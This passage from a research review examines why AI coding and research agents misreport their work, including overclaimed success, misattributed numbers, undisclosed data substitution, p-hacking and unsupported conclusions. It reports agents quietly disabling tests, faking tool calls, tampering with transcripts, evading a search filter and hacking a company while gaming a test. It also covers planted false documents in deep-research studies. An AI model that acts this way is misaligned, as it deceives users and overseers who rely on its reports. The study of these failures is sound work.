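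In ordinary coding, an overclaim often starts from something that did succeed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it examines as overstatements of success. In two cases, the agents had evidence for a smaller claim than the one they made. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done, but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the proposed change the user wanted updated was still the old version. The other said a program should start normally, although its test had never run the services the program depends on.

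### Real numbers in the wrong place

A log shows whether an agent opened a file, but it is harder to tell whether a number in a paper is the result of the experiment the paper describes. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numbers by hand in 18 of the papers that agents wrote for *Into the Unknown*, the study in which most papers failed the integrity gate. They set aside 45 numbers that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to the right result, found 47 in the agent's files only as something else, such as the result of a different experiment or run, and could not find 6 at all.

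The researchers deliberately chose a sample with many numbers that an automatic checker had already verified. After correcting for this, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers appear in the agent's files but belong to another source.

| What the paper reported | Where the number occurred in the files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the new method | A standard deviation from a different experiment |
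| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method | The result of the method it was meant to beat |
| An average error over three runs | The error of a single run, or a different kind of error |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |

Misattribution and fabrication need different corrections. If an agent reported the wrong number from a real experiment, the right one may be in another file, but if it invented the result, the experiment may never have happened and somebody has to run it.

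A check that only searches the files for a number will accept a misattributed one, such as the 12% in the statistics office example, because the number does appear in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers in their samples.

The weakness of the search also casts some doubt on the 81%. To see how often numbers match by coincidence, the researchers changed the last digits of real numbers to produce values that were certainly wrong. About 88% of these still matched something in the files, and about 72% did when bulk data was left out. A number that an agent had made up would therefore probably match something too, and an annotator following the rules would have labelled it as coming from the wrong source. This means the 81% alone can't show whether agents mixed up real numbers or invented them. The individual cases are better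 evidence. Giving the new method its rival's score looks like a real mix-up, while the match with the timer could easily be a coincidence.

Some of the six missing numbers came from earlier publications, and the agent may have calculated others without saving them, so their absence does not prove that it invented any.

Other evidence from the same benchmark favours confusion over fabrication as the explanation. The judge rarely found results typed directly into the code, but often found that a paper misdescribed the work. In typical cases, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repeats when the agent had run nine.

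### Substituted data and p-hacking

In May 2026 the computer scientist Nihar Shah told a conference on research integrity that two AI systems had made up data and p-hacked, meaning they ran an experiment many times and reported only the best outcome (summarized in Library Learning Space, 2026). The talk was based on an earlier study, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), which tested Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist-v2. Both systems take a research project from idea to finished paper, and in the study they ran on models that are now out of date.

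The researchers invented a task so that neither system could know the answers from training. A program had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. To catch systems that trained on the test answers, they secretly reversed 20% or 30% of those answers. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious.

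Neither the AI Scientist-v2 nor Agent Laboratory trained on the test answers in 20 runs. But the AI Scientist-v2 reported a score of 100% in three runs and 97% in another, because it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or data it had generated. Some of its papers did not disclose this. Agent Laboratory made such a substitution in two runs and disclosed neither. In its log, it gave faster training or prototyping as the reason.

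News coverage made this sound more calculated than it was. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reported that the agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected. The paper describes something closer to the drift in the previous section, where an agent switches to a more convenient dataset and doesn't report the change. Either behavior misleads the reader, and a score of 100% on substitute data does not answer the original question.

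The evidence for p-hacking comes from how the two systems choose which experiment to build on or report. Each system produces several candidates and has a model pick the best. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidates that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data, then reversed the test scores and left everything else alone. Test data is supposed to be used once, as a final check, so reversing those scores should not have affected the choice.

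| | Agent Laboratory | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the best candidate, original scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Picked the same candidate, test scores reversed | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Picked the worst candidate, original scores | 1.0% | 0% |
| Picked the same candidate, test scores reversed | 10.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems evidently favour whatever does well on the test data, and choosing among many attempts this way tends to select ones that scored well by luck. This is partly a fault of the scaffold, which shows the test scores to the model making the choice. The resulting paper can therefore overstate its findings without any intent to deceive.

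These faults were almost impossible to detect from the finished papers alone. Luo and colleagues had an LLM judge look for four kinds of flaw, using 200 projects for each kind, half of them flawed. Given only the paper, the judge was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, its accuracy rose to 74%. It caught 78% of the flawed projects but wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. The researchers had planted some of the flaws by hand, which may have made them easier or harder to find than natural ones.

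A given flaw may appear in fewer than half of real papers. If 10 papers in 100 had it, a judge with those error rates would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag 27 others, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right. The warnings are still useful for deciding which logs a person should read first.

### The incentive to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that both stages of training encourage language models to produce plausible falsehoods. This is the best-known explanation for false statements by language models, but it concerns question answering rather than agents.

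In the first stage of training, the model learns to produce text that resembles a huge collection of documents. Some facts in those documents, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that saw such a fact only once has little basis for predicting it. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

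Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring discourages this. It gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. So if two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will rank above the one that admits what it doesn't know.

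A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs m points, a guess earns on average

p − (1 − p)m,

which is above zero only when p is greater than m/(1 + m). To make guessing worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set m/(1 + m) equal to t and solve for m:

m = t/(1 − t).

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%. A model with 60% confidence in its answer should guess at the 50% threshold, where it gains 0.2 points on average. It should abstain at the 75% threshold, because guessing would lose 0.6 points on average.

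Nature published a version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that benchmarks don't train models by themselves, so the argument depends on developers training models to do well under this kind of scoring.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that rewarding models only for right answers improves their accuracy on the problems they train on, but often makes their stated confidence less accurate and increases the rate of wrong answers on other kinds of problem. They then had models state their confidence with each answer and added a Brier score to the reward, which penalizes confident wrong answers more than hesitant ones. This improved both accuracy and calibration. The results support the claim that rewards affect how readily a model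 bluffs, but they come from question answering, not long agent runs.

### Rewards for looking finished

The guessing argument doesn't apply directly to reports of work. An agent doesn't need to guess whether it opened a file, because its tool calls are in the trajectory, though the grader may not know whether it did.

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a report that looks complete, 0.4 for an honest account of half-finished work, and 0 for a false claim that it catches. If the grader catches 30% of false claims, a false claim scores 0.7 on average, compared with 0.4 for honesty. Honesty scores higher only if the grader catches more than 60%. Penalties also help. If each false claim the grader caught scored −1 instead of 0, false claims would average 0.4, the same as honesty. Training strengthens whichever behaviour scores higher, even if the model never does this arithmetic.

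Smyth and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind and describe two versions of it. In one, graders checked only the summary and gave good marks to false reports, so training taught the model to write them. In the other, the training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it reported. Aiming to do the work and aiming to report it done therefore earned the same reward, and the model may have learned the second aim. The difference would show only later, on a job tedious enough that the model skipped part of it. Better graders would help with the first problem but not the second, which would require harder training tasks.

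There is some direct evidence that training can reward false reports of success. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. Perhaps this training did not generalize from impossible tasks to merely tedious ones, or the rest of the training still encouraged false claims.

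The theory also fits METR's finding that cheating is concentrated in its hardest tasks, because a false claim saves more effort when the work is harder. Nobody has yet tested the theory properly on reports of work. A good experiment would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, with graders who see the whole trajectory for one copy and only the final report for the other. It would then compare how often each copy overclaims.

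### Missing and second-hand records

An agent might also misreport its work because compaction has deleted or garbled its record of what it did. This would explain many misattributed numbers, even if the agent had no incentive to misreport.

Lost records explain the OverclaimBench results less well, because the files fitted into the context window. If lost records were the main problem, longer runs should also produce less honest papers, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no such link in *Into the Unknown* once they accounted for the agent and the task. This is only indirect evidence, since an agent can spend most of a long run waiting for a job to finish, which makes running time a crude measure of how much it has forgotten.

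An agent can also lack records because it never had them, for example when its subagents do the reading. Smyth and colleagues tested this in 1,200 further runs with six models, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the rest.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
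| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegating to subagents made the reviews much more thorough, but those that were still incomplete were more likely to mislead. The lead agents may have assumed that their subagents had covered everything. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The incomplete reviews with and without delegation are not strictly comparable, because delegation completed many reviews that would otherwise have been incomplete. Across all runs, the share of misleading reports fell from 46% to about 30% with delegation, so a user would still be better off using subagents.

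An agent can misreport a text even when it has that text in front of it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign off on the proof. In some runs, the model approved it. In its reports on those runs, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, and said it had checked the argument line by line. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that the model may have reconstructed a familiar proof instead of checking the one it was given. If so, nothing in the model's report would suggest that the check had failed.

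### Do agents know that their reports are false?

How to prevent false reports depends on their cause. Better record-keeping would help a careless agent, but an agent that misleads deliberately could falsify the records too.

A few logs are hard to explain as carelessness. When Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method, the agents knew that repeated runs would inflate their scores, yet they omitted or barely mentioned those runs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes agents that reasoned that they should not disable tests and then quietly disabled them, and others that falsely claimed a review agent had approved their work.

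The clearest case comes from a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be running in isolation, hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Forgetfulness does not explain these faked calls. Agents that expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts had also tried ways of tampering with them.

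These cases don't show that agents generally set out to deceive. Agents also report results that make them look bad, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with its negative result on the TabPFN question. In the OverclaimBench release check, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 files in one run and reported that it had read them all, "not a sample". In another run of the same task, it opened 167 and explained which groups of files it had covered only by searching. Neither a settled policy of deception nor an inability to keep track of files would easily explain the second report. Since the model, the task and the amount of work were nearly the same, small differences between runs seem to be enough to change whether an agent reports its work accurately.

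Luo and colleagues also checked whether the two systems deliberately chose measures that flattered their results, and found no evidence that they did. They gave the systems two equally valid measures of success and arranged the test data so that results would look worse on one or the other. In what looks like carelessness, Agent Laboratory reported only one particular measure in all 20 runs when the instructions listed it first, whether or not it gave the better result.

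To show that an agent intended to deceive, a researcher would need evidence that it had the correct information and that its report depended on what the reader was likely to find out. The researcher can test the first condition by neutrally asking the agent, immediately after its report, which files it opened. If the agent claimed to have read every file but now correctly names only some of them, missing records can't explain the false claim.

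To test whether agents report differently when they expect to be checked, a researcher could warn some of them that someone will compare their report with the log. Fewer false claims after a warning would suggest that agents adjust their reports to the chance of being caught. But the warning might simply prompt them to look at their records, so a second group should be reminded to check the log without any mention of an audit. The results would point to intent only if the warned agents made fewer false claims than the reminded ones.

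The direction of the errors would also help show whether agents are merely careless, since careless errors should sometimes make the work look worse than it was. The papers that claimed 400 rounds of training instead of 320, and ten repeats instead of nine, both overstated their work, but two examples prove very little. OverclaimBench can't settle this, because it did not check whether agents that opened every file ever claimed to have read less. Someone could sort the 47 misattributed numbers by whether each mistake favoured the agent's own method. A strong bias towards favourable mistakes would be evidence against pure carelessness, though training could produce that bias without any deliberate choice by the agent.

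The most direct evidence that an agent knowingly misreported its work would be written reasoning in which it states the truth and then decides to report something else. The absence of such reasoning would be much weaker evidence of an honest mistake, because models often omit from their written reasoning the factors that drove their answers.

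## Why do agents draw conclusions that their evidence does not support?

An agent can read real sources, run experiments and copy every number correctly, yet still draw a conclusion that does not follow. The TabPFN agent did this when it tried a handful of signals without success and concluded that no signal could work. Checking such a report against its log may reveal no false statements about the work, so researchers have to examine how the agent used its evidence. They have found agents that trusted a source too readily, did not revise a belief, or computed the right answer but reported a different one.

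### From the question to the report

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, gave 100 questions to six deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. The researchers split each trajectory into individual planned steps and claims, then used language models to check the steps against the user's question and the claims against the documents the agent had retrieved.

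| Stage | What went wrong | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Ignored one of the user's conditions | 4% to 28% of conditions |
| | Planned a step that departed from the question | 0.4% to 4% of steps |
| | Planned a step based on an earlier unsupported claim | 0.2% to 2% of steps |
| Reading | Made a claim that no retrieved document supported | 10% to 15% of claims |
| | Cited the wrong document for a claim that another one supported | 7% to 21% of claims |
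| Combining | Passed over relevant evidence | Score of 0.10 to 0.48 (1 is worst) |

These rates are probably higher than an ordinary user would see. Zhan and colleagues picked 75 of the questions because two other agents had done especially badly on them, and altered another 25 so that they had no answer.

Suppose the statistics office asks an agent what published studies have found about the office's new method when rich people leave the income question blank. While planning, the agent may leave out the condition about rich people and accept studies in which answers were missing at random. Every claim in its report could then be true of those studies, but the report would answer a different question. In the experiment, agents ignored conditions like this much more often than they planned steps that actively departed from the question.

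The search may then turn up the wrong studies. Jung, Diniz and colleagues read 20 logs from agents answering medical questions (*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, 2026). In six, the agent had chosen its sources badly, for example by preferring older studies to newer and better ones or using studies of the wrong patients or treatments.

Most reading errors are the invented and misattributed claims described in the previous section. But an agent can also read a relevant study correctly and then leave it out. To measure this, Zhan and colleagues grouped similar passages, ranked the groups by relevance to the question, and penalised agents that used low-ranked groups while ignoring high-ranked ones. Agents used far fewer passages from late searches than from early ones, even when the late searches returned more relevant documents. The researchers suggest that agents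 settle on their early findings and stop attending to better ones. That is plausible, but an agent that already had a good answer would also use fewer late passages.

The study also reports that agents prefer information that many passages repeat. Among the most relevant quarter of groups of passages, agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. This difference could be an artefact of the measure, which counts a group as used if the agent used even one of its passages. An agent that picked passages at random, with a 5% chance of using each, would ignore 86% of groups of three and 74% of groups of six.

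Finally, the agent has to decide whether its evidence is enough to answer the question. The study included 25 questions with a short answer and 25 with no answer. Gemini's agent never recognised that a question had no answer, even with two tries at each. Salesforce's agent recognised 80% of the unanswerable questions but got none of the answerable ones right. OpenAI's agent scored 28% on both kinds.

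### How well do conclusions match those of experts?

Jung and colleagues built a benchmark, SciConBench, from reviews published by Cochrane, in which experts gather the studies on a medical question, judge their quality and summarise their combined findings. The benchmark had 9,214 questions by October 2026. Each question comes from a review's stated objectives, and the reference answer is the review's conclusion. The agent has to search the web and write a one-paragraph conclusion.

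An agent could look up the Cochrane review, so the researchers put a filter between the agent and the web. It removes pages from Cochrane's websites, search results with "Cochrane" or the review's title in their own titles, and results published after the review. Without a filter, many agents would have found the answer. For every agent that regularly used Google, the filter blocked material in at least half of its searches. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around an early version of the filter by using a review's identification number it had memorised to fetch the text from a medical database.

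To score a conclusion, the researchers split it into single facts and have an LLM judge compare them with the Cochrane review. If s is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, and c is the share it contradicts, then

precision = s × (1 − c).

Recall is the share of facts in the experts' conclusion that the agent's conclusion also contains. Factual F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

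Suppose an agent writes 20 facts, and the review supports 10 of them and contradicts 2. Its precision is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. If it covers 4 of the experts' 10 facts, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is about 0.42.

The best agent in the preprint, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, averaged an F1 of 0.337 on 268 recent reviews. SciConBench's live dashboard adds new reviews and models each month, and the best score in the September 2026 release was 0.411.

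| Model | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research (preprint) | 0.337 | 0.441 | 0.342 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.411 | 0.440 | 0.450 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 0.324 | 0.284 | 0.463 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.312 | 0.264 | 0.481 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.299 | 0.300 | 0.372 |

The September scores come from a different set of 185 reviews, so they are only roughly comparable with the preprint's. GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than o3-deep-research entirely because it covered more of the experts' facts; its precision was no better.

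A fact the review doesn't support may still be true, so an F1 of 0.411 does not mean that 41% of the conclusions were right. Of the facts o3-deep-research wrote, the review supported 45%, contradicted 6%, and neither supported nor contradicted the rest. The researchers scored the Cochrane authors' own conclusions the same way and got 0.95, but they did not test a second group of experts working independently, who would surely score lower.

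The preprint also reports that 73% of o3-deep-research's conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. Each conclusion had about 30 facts, so even if none of them contradicted the review, a judge that wrongly marked 3% of facts as contradictions would flag about 60% of the conclusions. The judge's labels are noisy. It agreed with two doctors on about 70% of the labels used for precision, which is also how often the doctors agreed with each other.

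Comparing the same models with and without the web is more informative, because the judge's errors should affect both conditions in roughly the same way.

| Model | F1 without the web | F1 with the web, reviews blocked | F1 with the web, reviews available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.300 | 0.344 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.297 | 0.382 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.194 | 0.213 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.320 | 0.469 |

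When the reviews were blocked, none of these models did clearly better by searching the literature than by answering from memory. Two improved a lot when they could find the finished review. These two evidently gained much more from the experts' conclusion than from the studies behind it.

In 18 of the 20 logs that Jung and colleagues read, the agent made errors when it combined its evidence. Agents often turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that a treatment works, sometimes after retrieving the Cochrane review. For example, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that high-quality evidence showed that the DASH diet, which is meant to lower blood pressure, helped prevent heart disease. The review rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low and called the effect on major outcomes inconclusive.

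Some of the apparent errors are debatable. For example, o3-deep-research wrote that large trials had found no significant benefit from early open surgery for bleeding in the brain. The researchers count this as reversing the review's conclusion that surgery to remove the clot may help. But the agent named two trials and one kind of surgery, so its statement may be accurate, though too narrow.

### Trusting a source too readily

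An agent can find the right studies and still draw unsupported conclusions if it cannot judge their quality. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* tests this by giving models the same studies the experts used, so a poor search can't explain the errors. On its benchmark, MedEvidence, most models were overconfident, and all were less sceptical of low-quality findings than the experts.

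Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested whether agents would believe a source that was plainly wrong. For each of 100 research questions, they chose a conclusion they had checked was false and added documents supporting it to the material the agent could retrieve. They measured the false-conclusion adoption rate, the percentage of completed reports that endorse the false conclusion. Reports that only mention the conclusion or argue against it do not count.

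They tested two open-source scaffolds, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. No report reached the false conclusion without the added documents, but 54.7% did on average when one was added. Two to five documents raised the rate only slightly, to between 58% and 61%, so the agents did not require a second source to confirm the first.

Timing mattered much more. The average rate was 40.5% when the false documents arrived before the research began, 44.2% when they arrived during it, and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Doing more research after the documents arrive evidently gives an agent some chance to find better evidence, but an agent that is about to write rarely checks.

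Agents were also more likely to adopt false conclusions from sources that looked credible. They adopted 61% of the false conclusions from documents that looked like scientific papers and 37.5% of those from documents that looked like social media posts. Google's Gemini Deep Research, which the researchers also tested, was able to discount some sources. It adopted only 8% of false conclusions from obscure institutions, but 54% of those from apparently authoritative ones.

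The models could usually have caught these errors. All three were among the five models that had screened the documents, and the researchers kept only documents that all five judged misleading after searching the web. The same models accepted these documents in the middle of a long investigation, when nobody had asked them to check.

The rates apply only to investigations in which an agent could encounter a planted document, so they do not measure how often agents are misled in ordinary use. Some of the false conclusions were about made-up events or results. A search may find nothing to confirm such a claim, but it will rarely find a page that contradicts it. The study did not test how often people would accept the same documents.

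Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. Before the research, they told the agent to treat its findings as unverified until confirmed. A second agent then checked the finished report claim by claim.

| Defence | Adoption rate across the three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60% to 76% |
| Instruction before the research | 37% to 57% |
| Check after the research | 20% to 58% |
| Both | 15% to 62% |

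Using both defences worked best for two of the models. For the third, Intern-S1-Pro, the rate was 62% with both, slightly higher than with either one alone. One possible reason is that the second agent searched the same material as the first, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation.

### Failing to revise a belief

An agent may also gather good evidence and then ignore it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) tested agents in eight scientific fields. Some tasks, such as simulating a molten material, followed a known procedure. Others, such as identifying the metals dissolved in an unknown solution, required the agent to form and test hypotheses. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

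An LLM then labelled the steps in a sample of the trajectories as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and marked which steps drew on which others. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the sample contained 619 trajectories.

| What happened in the trajectory | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
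| It ignored evidence it had gathered at least once | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| It revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| It used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

N. M. Anoop Krishnan, a materials scientist who co-wrote the paper, told Science News that AI does not change its hypothesis or plan even when clear evidence counts against it.

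The figures do not fully support such a strong statement. A trajectory counts toward the 68% if the agent ignored even one result, and the rate was highest, at 82%, in the procedural tasks, which included the ones the agents did best. Much of the evidence they ignored in those tasks probably made no difference. The 26% is also a share of all trajectories, including any where the agent's first hypothesis was right and needed no revision.

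In another experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues started some agents partway through an earlier successful run, with all its steps and results up to that point in their context. In procedural tasks, the first one or two steps were enough to improve performance. In tasks that required testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they had almost the entire run, so a bad start can't be the main reason they failed.

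How much an agent should revise a belief depends on how strong the new evidence is. Suppose the office's agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the new method is better, and then a small pilot shows no improvement. If a pilot that small would miss a real improvement 70% of the time, and would show none 95% of the time if there were none to find, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 0.53.

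The agent should therefore become only slightly less confident. It would be wrong to drop the method at this point, as the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did with their best ideas. But after five independent pilots with the same result, the probability falls to about 25%. An agent that dismissed each pilot as too weak to matter would never lower its estimate that far.

Current models can do this calculation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models without reasoning violate Bayes' rule, but that modern reasoning models compute the exact probabilities when the problem determines them, and stay consistent over ten or more pieces of data. In real research, nobody gives the agent the probabilities it needs, such as a 70% chance that a pilot would miss an improvement. The agent has to notice that a result bears on one of its beliefs and then estimate how strongly.

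Agents may not revise their beliefs unless something prompts them to. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that planned its own work and moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence, then to more hypotheses or tests. It never stated a belief and updated it in light of the results. However, an agent could revise a belief without recording the change, and the labels in Ríos-García and colleagues' study would also miss this. The evidence that agents fail to revise their beliefs is therefore weaker than the evidence that they trust sources too readily, especially for current models.

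### Losing a correct finding before the report

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had already computed the right answer. The agents used PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and minerals, to answer 158 multiple-choice questions. PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulations from the agents' logs and see exactly when an agent had computed the right value, whether it saw that value, and whether it gave it as the answer.

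In one condition, the scaffold put the simulator's report directly into the agent's context window. In the other, it saved the report as a file and gave the agent a table of contents, as many scaffolds now do with long outputs to save space. The agent could also have the simulator write chosen values to a second file, which showed the same results with more digits.

When the report was in a file, three GPT models did not open it in 42% to 60% of runs and mostly answered from the second file. In one example, the report gave a pH (a measure of acidity) of 2.751 and the agent's own file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only its own file, cut off the last digits instead of rounding, and chose the wrong option, 2.750. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the report in only about a tenth of its runs, and its accuracy did not detectably drop.

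The results for GPT-5.2 show where the correct answers went.

| GPT-5.2 | Report in context | Report in a file | Report in a file, with an instruction to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed the right value | 65.0% | 62.5% | 63.1% |
| Saw it, if computed | 96.6% | 90.7% | 95.4% |
| Answered correctly, if seen | 95.3% | 82.4% | 98.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 67.7% | 58.0% | 66.8% |

The agent computed the right value almost equally often in every condition, but gave it as the answer less often when the report was in a file. To confirm the cause, Zhang and colleagues stopped runs just after the first successful simulation, then continued each one twice, once with the report in the agent's context and once with the report in a file. GPT-5.2 got 71.2% of the questions right in the first case and 61.8% in the second.

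Telling the agents which file to trust almost eliminated the problem. Telling them to round correctly did not help, even though cutting off digits was the most obvious mistake. The instruction to use the report also made GPT-5.4 about eight points more accurate, even though saving the report as a file had not lowered its overall score. With the file saved, the model had computed the right value more often, which offset the correct answers it later lost.

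The wrong options often differed from the right one only in the last digit, so agents lost marks for a slip that would rarely matter in research. But that slip accounts for only about a fifth of GPT-5.1's loss. In some other cases, the agent's own file contained a different quantity from the one in the question, and the agent answered with that. This mistake could easily happen in a long investigation that produces dozens of files, including pilot results, abandoned versions and summaries.

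## Is reliability improving as models get stronger?

Newer models have replaced many of the ones in these studies, so some of the failures may no longer occur. Stronger agents succeed more often, which by itself makes them more likely to succeed several times in a row. They have improved much less at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. There are too few repeated tests on open-ended research itself to show a clear trend.

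### Evidence that reliability follows capability

Scores have risen most steeply on the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. The score is the share of projects on which graders judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the index. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

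The index measures how often agents succeed, but a rise this large must also make them somewhat more consistent. An agent with a 41.3% success rate would succeed twice in a row on 41.3% of projects if it always succeeded on the same ones, and on 17% if it had an independent 41.3% chance on every attempt. A mix of easy and hard projects would put the figure in between. The best agent of 2025 could not have succeeded twice in a row on more than 2.5% of projects, so this kind of reliability has risen at least sixfold.

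Agents' reports have become more accurate too. In *Into the Unknown*, 11 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed the integrity gate, while none of the papers by Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5 did. METR expects the 99% time horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon.

Even if that expectation is correct, dependable agents could still take a very long time to arrive. The table applies METR's logistic formula to a task that takes a person one hour, with the slope from the earlier example (β = 0.6).

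| 50% time horizon | Chance of completing a one-hour task |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 12 hours | 82% |
| 100 hours | 94% |
| 2,100 hours | 99% |

Each doubling of the 50% horizon cuts the odds of failure by about a third. To complete a one-hour task 99% of the time, an agent would need a 50% horizon of roughly a working year. Nobody has tested the curve that far out, so the last row is only an illustration. But it shows how the length of task an agent can complete reliably could double every time its 50% horizon doubles and still be far shorter than that horizon.

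### Evidence that reliability lags

*HAL Reliability Evaluation*, by the Princeton University group behind the twelve reliability metrics, reports that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the structured customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, which is more open-ended but still far from open research.

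Part of the lag comes from how the group measures reliability. Most agents already have robustness scores close to the maximum, which leaves little room for improvement, and outcome consistency is as high for steady failure as for steady success. An agent that improved from a 20% to an 80% chance of success on every task would have a consistency score of 0.36 before and after. On the Remote Labor Index, an agent with a 2.5% chance on every project would score 0.90 because it almost always fails, while one with a 41.3% chance would score 0.03.

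The same quirk may help explain another Princeton University finding, that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The group itself attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem, which makes their runs vary more.

Neither of these quirks can explain why discrimination has stagnated. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, but their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before, and in some cases worse. Better discrimination is probably the improvement that would most help someone who has a hundred finished reports and time to check twenty. The group notes that developers have made progress on calibration and safety, and suggests that they have not yet deliberately trained for consistency or discrimination. If so, these two may lag because developers have focused on other things, and they could improve quickly.

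A stronger model can also behave worse in some respects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, for example by taking actions nobody had asked for, though this was still rare. GPT-5.6 Sol also had the highest rate of cheating in METR's tests.

### Sixteen tries at an easy question

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether strong models can answer easy questions every time. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, such as the same puzzle with different names or colours. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people had answered the original correctly.

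Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in total. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but by the same estimate they would get all 16 right in only 86% of families on average.

Most of that drop comes from requiring every try to be correct, and Kelly and colleagues say some widening is expected. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The real models did much better because their errors cluster on a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so its four answers to a given question were almost always all right or all wrong.

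It therefore resembles agent A, the earlier example that always fails on the same tasks, except that its failures are much harder to anticipate. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family of four questions, it usually failed on only one of them and answered the other three correctly every time. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question.

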